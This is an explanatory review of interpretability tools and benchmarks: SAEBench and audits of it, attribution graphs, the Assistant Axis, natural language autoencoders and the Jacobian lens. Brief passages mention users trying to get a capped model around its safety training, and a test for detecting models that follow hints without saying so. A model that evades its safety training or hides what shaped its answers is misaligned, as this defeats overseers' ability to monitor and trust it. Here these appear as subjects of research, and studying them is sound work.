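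The ideal accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Removing the features for "dentist" should make the dentist classifier less accurate without affecting the classifiers for attorneys and architects. If the dentist classifier loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.09. The last measure, unlearning, tests whether turning features down can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its answers on subjects such as history.

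### What SAEBench found

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, led on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. During training, a small group of features has to reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and finally the whole set. The small group therefore needs general features, and these have to cover "short" because the group doesn't contain a specialised feature for it.

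The lead held in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features per token but often disappeared above it. Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. If the other measures are sound, someone who looked only at reconstruction would have picked the wrong design.

Larger SAEs of every kind reconstructed better and had more interpretable features. But most kinds did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits a concept into many narrow features, so that removing 20 of them no longer removes the concept. Matryoshka SAEs improved on SCR as they grew and got only slightly worse on absorption. No level of sparsity suited every task. Having fewer active features often improved interpretability, while having more improved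 reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

SAEBench acknowledges that most of its measures need labelled concepts and so test only a small part of each SAE. It also reports that the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model only weakly represents concepts such as professions. It does not combine the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

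One early result had already reversed. In the December 2024 beta, SAEs of the original ReLU design had less absorption than newer kinds, but once the team trained them better, they had the most. Karvonen and colleagues think the first batch had scored well because many of its features were dead, meaning never active.

### Chanin's audit

In May 2026 David Chanin published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench. Chanin had worked on the benchmark's absorption measure and is now at Decode Research, Lin's organisation. He calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs and recommends that people stop using two of its measures, TPP and SCR.

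The simplest of his three tests was to run each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any variation in the score must then be noise. TPP with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. To decide how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them, Chanin multiplies the standard deviation by 3.93, which allows for noise in both scores and for having only five runs to estimate it from:

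$$3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$$

So if one SAE scores 0.094, another has to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, before a researcher can call it better with 95% confidence. The problem is worse in SAEBench's main results, which come from removing 20 features. The average score there is 0.045, and the same formula requires a gap of about 0.063 between two SAEs, which is larger than the average score.

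Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training, assuming that a good measure should rise as an SAE learns. TPP fell for all four SAEs when he removed 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of the four even when he removed only 10. The SAEBench team's earlier finding that absorption increases with training weakens this evidence. A measure of how well an SAE separates concepts might fall because the SAE is getting worse at separating them.

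The remaining test avoids that difficulty by using artificial activations, built from 16,384 features that Chanin knew in advance. He trained 35 SAEs on them and checked whether those that had found the true features also got the best scores. For TPP with 10 features removed, there was almost no correlation (−0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500, where the better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, an artificial SAE that contained the exact true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

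The original paper had already reported a result that cast doubt on TPP. SAEs trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of comparing different models and cautioned against blaming the measure. Given the audit's findings, their explanation seems too favorable to TPP.

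The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets where the original uses 5, and its scores barely changed between runs. But it did poorly at distinguishing SAEs that differed in only one setting. On a set of four such SAEs, only seven of 34 scores showed clear differences. Four came from the basic reconstruction statistics, two from sae-probes and one from RAVEL.

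Sae-probes also cannot detect faults in an SAE's decoder, because it uses only the encoder, as do ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretability. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every feature had the wrong direction, its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Steering and the logit-lens words on Neuronpedia's feature pages both depend on the decoder's directions. TPP, SCR and RAVEL all detected the damage. Without TPP and SCR, RAVEL is the only measure of concepts in the audit that tests the decoder.

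The audit changes how much of SAEBench's main finding still stands:

| Measure | Do Matryoshka SAEs lead? | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | No | Reliable |
| Automated interpretability | No | Usable, but poor at separating SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Yes | Usable, but sae-probes is better |
| RAVEL | Yes | Overall score usable |
| Feature absorption | Yes | Not audited |
| SCR | Yes | Avoid |
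| TPP | Yes | Avoid |
| Unlearning | No | Not audited |

Two of the five Matryoshka leads no longer count for much. The sparse probing lead was never strong, since Karvonen and colleagues had noted that scores on that measure fell in a narrow range. That leaves RAVEL and absorption. Chanin reasonably left absorption out because it diagnoses one particular fault and is not a general measure of quality, but this means nobody has put it through the same tests. The finding that most SAEs separate concepts less well as they grow rested mainly on absorption and SCR, so it has lost one of its two main sources of evidence. The advice on sparsity is better supported, because reconstruction, RAVEL and interpretability already score best at different levels of sparsity.

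The episode is a good argument for Lin's policy of sharing, which let Chanin download the SAEs, rerun the code and compare nine scores with the published ones. Eight agreed to within 0.012. But faults in a shared benchmark can also spread to work built on it. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) built a cheaper test of interpretability that needs no language model as judge. They treated SAEBench's interpretability scores as the correct answers and adjusted their formula until its ranking of 48 SAEs had a correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's, so any bias in those scores would carry over to the new test.

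### Trained SAEs against random ones

A more basic worry is that an SAE could score well without having learned any of the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting points. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A third version had a random encoder.

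These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on such measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

The word "random" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The interpretability and RAVEL figures come from the soft-frozen version, whose limit still lets directions change a lot during training. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated target, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fully frozen directions, the RAVEL score fell to about 0.56. The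 sparse probing figure comes from a fully frozen decoder, but sparse probing doesn't use the decoder. With a random encoder, the sparse probing score was 0.64.

The trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. When Chanin randomised a whole SAE, it did far worse than the trained one on all six measures in the audit, scoring 0.29 on RAVEL, for example, against 0.70. So scores on these measures differ clearly between a trained SAE and a random one. But the frozen versions show that an SAE can get most of the available score with much less learning than people had assumed, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a small difference in scores to argue for a new design.

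In the other half of the study, which is harder to answer, Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, a close relative that applies its limit across many tokens at once, found only 3 of the 3,200 features under the same conditions.

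On the more realistic artificial data that Chanin used, TopK again matched the true features best, and Matryoshka, the leader on SAEBench, came last. This is another reason to be careful with the Matryoshka result, but it doesn't settle which of the two is better on a real language model. Frozen TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success depends on the artificial setup.

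### SAEs in practical tasks

Researchers can get around the problem of unknown features by testing whether SAEs help with a task that matters. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Partly because of this, the team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

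*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), whose datasets are the basis of sae-probes, tested SAEs in conditions that ought to favour them, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that promising results had fooled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

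Some results favour SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues list studies in which SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce. Each was a single case, and the comparisons varied in rigour. Google DeepMind did not abandon SAEs, and nine months after the negative results it released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set so far, which includes Matryoshka SAEs.

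These positions are compatible. Researchers can train a linear probe only if they know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. In that case, the probe takes fewer resources than an SAE and usually works better. An SAE might still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. SAEBench provides little evidence about that use, because most of its measures start from concepts that people have already labelled.

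## Circuit tracing and other joint releases with Anthropic

Researchers who want to know how a model reached a particular answer don't know beforehand which steps to look for. A list of the active SAE features isn't enough, because many of them don't affect the answer and the list doesn't show which features caused which. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of those causes for one prompt and one next word. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the public version of their method was Neuronpedia's first joint release with the company.

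### Making an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block called the MLP, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. The first step is to replace every MLP with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and sparse features, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the input.

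A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic prefers, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $a^k$ for the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

This gives simpler graphs, because one feature can take the place of a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

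Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. So for each prompt, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction of it, and add it back as an "error node" so that the total matches the model exactly on that prompt. But an error node is only a list of numbers, with no label and no links leading into it.

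The next step is to hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, along with the scaling factors that keep activations in range. Effects then simply add up. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$, the strength of the link is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\,e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations, $e_t$ is the direction the target's encoder looks for, and $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a signal from the first place to the second. This is the per-layer form, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses for a model that reads images. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its $w$ is a sum of such terms. Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5, which makes a link of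 6. If another feature contributes −2 and an error node contributes 1, the target's total is 5, and that is its activation as long as it exceeds the feature's threshold. Links to the output words work the same way.

A short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps the nodes and links that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, so a researcher reads their feature pages, groups similar features into "supernodes" and draws a smaller diagram by hand.

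Much of this comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which traced the strongest paths through a model's transcoders and merged them into one graph so that no contribution counted twice. In both methods, a transcoder can produce the right output by a different route from the model's own. Researchers therefore finish by turning a group of features up or down in the model itself and checking whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

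### From Dallas to Austin

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model assigned "Austin" a probability of 44.1%. In the resulting graph, a group of Texas features stood between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that the model first identified the state and then its capital. A graph for the same question about Oakland had California features in that position.

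They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21 only. The probability of "Austin" fell to 8.7%. "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely words, became the most likely at 30.3%. This suggests that the California features did more than make the model mention California, since it predicted the state's capital.

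Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, ran similar tests on Neuronpedia. With the Texas group suppressed, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. With the "capital" group suppressed, it answered "Texas". Lin wrote that this "doesn't prove" the hypothesis but is "pretty strong evidence" for it. That seems right, since the changes were much larger than any the model would normally undergo, but each altered the answer as the two-step account predicts.

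*The Circuits Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, notes that the Gemma graph also has direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The 8.7% left on "Austin" may come from these shortcuts, or the intervention may have been incomplete.

Interventions can also have side effects. Gemma normally continued the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish features, Gemma switched to English as they expected, but it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics", a team Jordan never played for.

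### Who built what, and who used it

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lists the contributors to the public release of 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, led by Lin and Tigges, connected the library to Neuronpedia. The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

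Lin's team made circuit tracing easier to use. On Neuronpedia, a visitor could type a prompt, get a graph within seconds, read a label for each feature and share the result as a link. Previously, they would have needed a suitable graphics processor (GPU) and some skill in Python. The team did not invent the method or the algorithm, and Anthropic had already published the code for its graph viewer.

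The team also wrote a formal specification for graph files, based on Anthropic's format, and a checker that lists the errors in a file. Researchers could then upload graphs from other software or other models. Early examples were Goodfire's graph of GPT-2 Small and EleutherAI's graph of a small four-layer model.

Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks. By the August review, the total was over 7,000. That is more than 300 a day in the first two weeks and roughly 40 a day over the next eight, a normal pattern after a launch. We can't tell from these totals, or from the site's record of 100,000 requests from programs in a day, how many people were involved or whether they learned anything. One person may generate dozens of graphs while adjusting a prompt, and one script can make a large share of a day's requests. The request record also covers the whole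 site.

Research that depends on the tools is better evidence. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which presents a method for locating a fact in attribution graphs by editing the fact, uses Decode's copy of circuit-tracer and a modified version of Anthropic's viewer. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, wrote a program that searches any graph in Neuronpedia's format for recurring patterns of links, a technique from systems biology. Zheng Zhao and others at Meta trained their own transcoders, and Zhao and Hanna made circuit-tracer compatible with them.

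### What the graphs leave out

Lin co-wrote the August review, which had authors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It reports that several groups had reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, and it openly discusses the problems.

One limitation of attribution graphs is that each covers a single prompt. A graph can trace how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it adds any two numbers. To find the general method, a researcher has to compare many graphs, and the features may make this harder. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition contain no helix, only "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them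 for preserving information but not shape. A graph may therefore correctly show which inputs led to which output but misrepresent how the model organises numbers.

Error nodes are another problem because they are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important steps. Lindsey and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's words rather than from error nodes. In one experiment on GPT-2, they trained transcoders further to make the combined replacement predict text more like the original model. Its predictions did move closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so more than a quarter of the influence still came from errors. Adding a simple direct connection to each per-layer transcoder improved reconstruction but not the replacement score, which matches SAEBench's finding that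 a better score on an easy measure did not mean a better tool.

Ameisen and colleagues had already described how the graphs fall short when a prediction depends heavily on attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly links the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it can't explain that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, since the method holds attention fixed. They call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also found that predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

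In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, as a partial remedy. These graphs replace attention as well as the MLPs with sparse features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each attention feature, the site lists the pairs of features that made one token draw on another, which is the information missing in the Aunt Sally case. So far, users can generate such graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

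HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for browsing attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, followed two months later. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes its release on Neuronpedia with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. The example given is a head that, when the name of a beetle species recurs, attends to the token that came next the previous time. This is the Aunt Sally mechanism, but HeadVis shows individual heads rather than a graph.

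Support for other models grew faster. At first, Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. It added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, with a limit of 64 tokens. Chanin and colleagues reported that circuit-tracer has worked with any model in Transformers, the standard open-source library, since January 2026. Somebody still has to train transcoders for each model, which is expensive. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take over 130 terabytes, so most researchers keep only a small, changing sample. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an outside attempt to make training cross-layer transcoders more practical.

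Reading the graphs remains slow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relied on human experts to work out the final circuits. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group and label the features instead. It reports useful results on 15 graphs, all from one model, that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. But the grouping ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and links to other features, all of which a person tracing a circuit would use.

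### The Assistant Axis and natural language autoencoders

In the later joint releases, Anthropic or its fellows again supplied the method and Neuronpedia provided a way to try it. The Assistant Axis, from January 2026, is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how close the model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. Long or emotional conversations can make a model drift away from that character. Capping limits the drift by keeping the activations along this direction within a set range.

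Neuronpedia's demo runs the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B beside a capped version, so users can compare their answers in, for example, conversations about isolation or attempts to get around the model's safety training. Chanin and colleagues invited people to attack the capped model and warned that it was "not unbreakable of course". The prepared conversations make the idea clear, but they are selected examples and don't show how often capping fails.

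Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in May, turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes each NLA as a pair of language models. The verbalizer takes the activations at one token and generates a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals.

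This resembles OpenAI's test of neuron explanations and has a similar weakness, since a description may contain enough for a good reconstruction and still include false statements. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, and have asked for reliability tests that are hard to game.

Neuronpedia hosted NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and let each user request up to 120 explanations an hour. Lin and Chanin passed SAE features through the verbalizer and got some passable labels, though they had "no idea why" it worked. Scoring existing labels with the reconstructor almost always gave very bad results. Comparing a label's wording with the verbalizer's description worked somewhat better.

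Outsiders soon trained their own NLAs. Caleb DeLeeuw produced early ones for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found Xu's NLA "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but could not use it to reproduce more complex findings, such as a model planning ahead in a poem.

### The Jacobian lens

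The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, is a revision of the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens translates a layer's activations first:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar{J}_\ell\,x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling. $\bar{J}_\ell$ measures the average effect, over many prompts, of a small change at that layer on the model's final activations at the current token and later ones. If $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula is the ordinary logit lens.

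Anthropic's researchers argue that the lens reveals a "global workspace", a set of concepts that many parts of the model can use without putting them into words. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens partway through is "spiders". Users can also swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes, though Neuronpedia noticed that swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models. Neuronpedia added ten models in the first week and provided ready-made lenses for 36, the largest of them Llama 70B. The files are free to download as *jacobian lens*, and Anthropic's code can load them.

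Independent results have been mixed. A self-described beginner compared the two lenses on GPT-2 Small, measuring how highly each ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 Medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. It also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, where it should have an advantage. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. Ignoring the first 32 tokens of each sequence greatly improved its early layers, but it still did worse at every layer.

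This failure is real but narrow. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and it is best at predicting the next token. The experiment did not test intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, like the spider, which are the main reason for using the Jacobian lens.

Researchers with an advance copy of Anthropic's paper reproduced several of its main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to fit the lens. They judged the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, partly because it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. *JLence* is another reimplementation, for Qwen and Gemma models small enough to run on a Mac.

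A test of Neuronpedia's own lens for Qwen2.5-7B fits that judgement. In detecting when a model had followed a hint without saying so, the lens scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a baseline that only counted words in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens was better than using the text alone.

### Running the tools on larger models

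All these tools need access to a model's activations while it runs, and software that provides this is often slow. Fast language model servers get their speed partly by combining and rearranging computations, which makes the activations hard to reach. Lin's interp-engine, released in August 2026, builds on one such server, vLLM, which normally gives access only to the residual stream. Interp-engine provides 34 access points, including the output of attention, and gives them the same names in every supported model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a researcher can run one experiment on several models without rewriting it.

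Lin reported a 40-fold gain in throughput over Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In another test on the same model, a demonstration of the Jacobian lens finished about seven times faster with the same output. Much of the gain presumably comes from vLLM itself, because Transformers is not designed for fast serving. A comparison with unmodified vLLM would better show how much the extra access slows vLLM down. Lin's team also checked more than 50 models against other software and found errors in some of the other programs.

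Goodfire built a narrower system for its own research on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, another fast server, to save activations from a single layer. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten machines processed 3 billion tokens in six hours, which would have taken one machine about 60 hours. Goodfire used the compressed data, about 33 terabytes, to train an SAE and steer the model's reasoning as it generated text.

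The speeds aren't comparable because the models and tasks differ. Goodfire saved time by supporting only one model and one point in it, and by processing existing text instead of generating it, whereas Lin's engine has to support many models and kinds of experiment. Few of its users could afford the 80 GPUs Goodfire used, and Neuronpedia's hosted tools are useful to them mainly because someone else pays for the hardware.

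The public can run these tools only on open-weight models. Every model that Neuronpedia hosts is open-weight, including those from OpenAI. Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and visitors to Neuronpedia can browse the graphs it published. They can't generate a new graph for Claude or test a published one by changing its features, because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.
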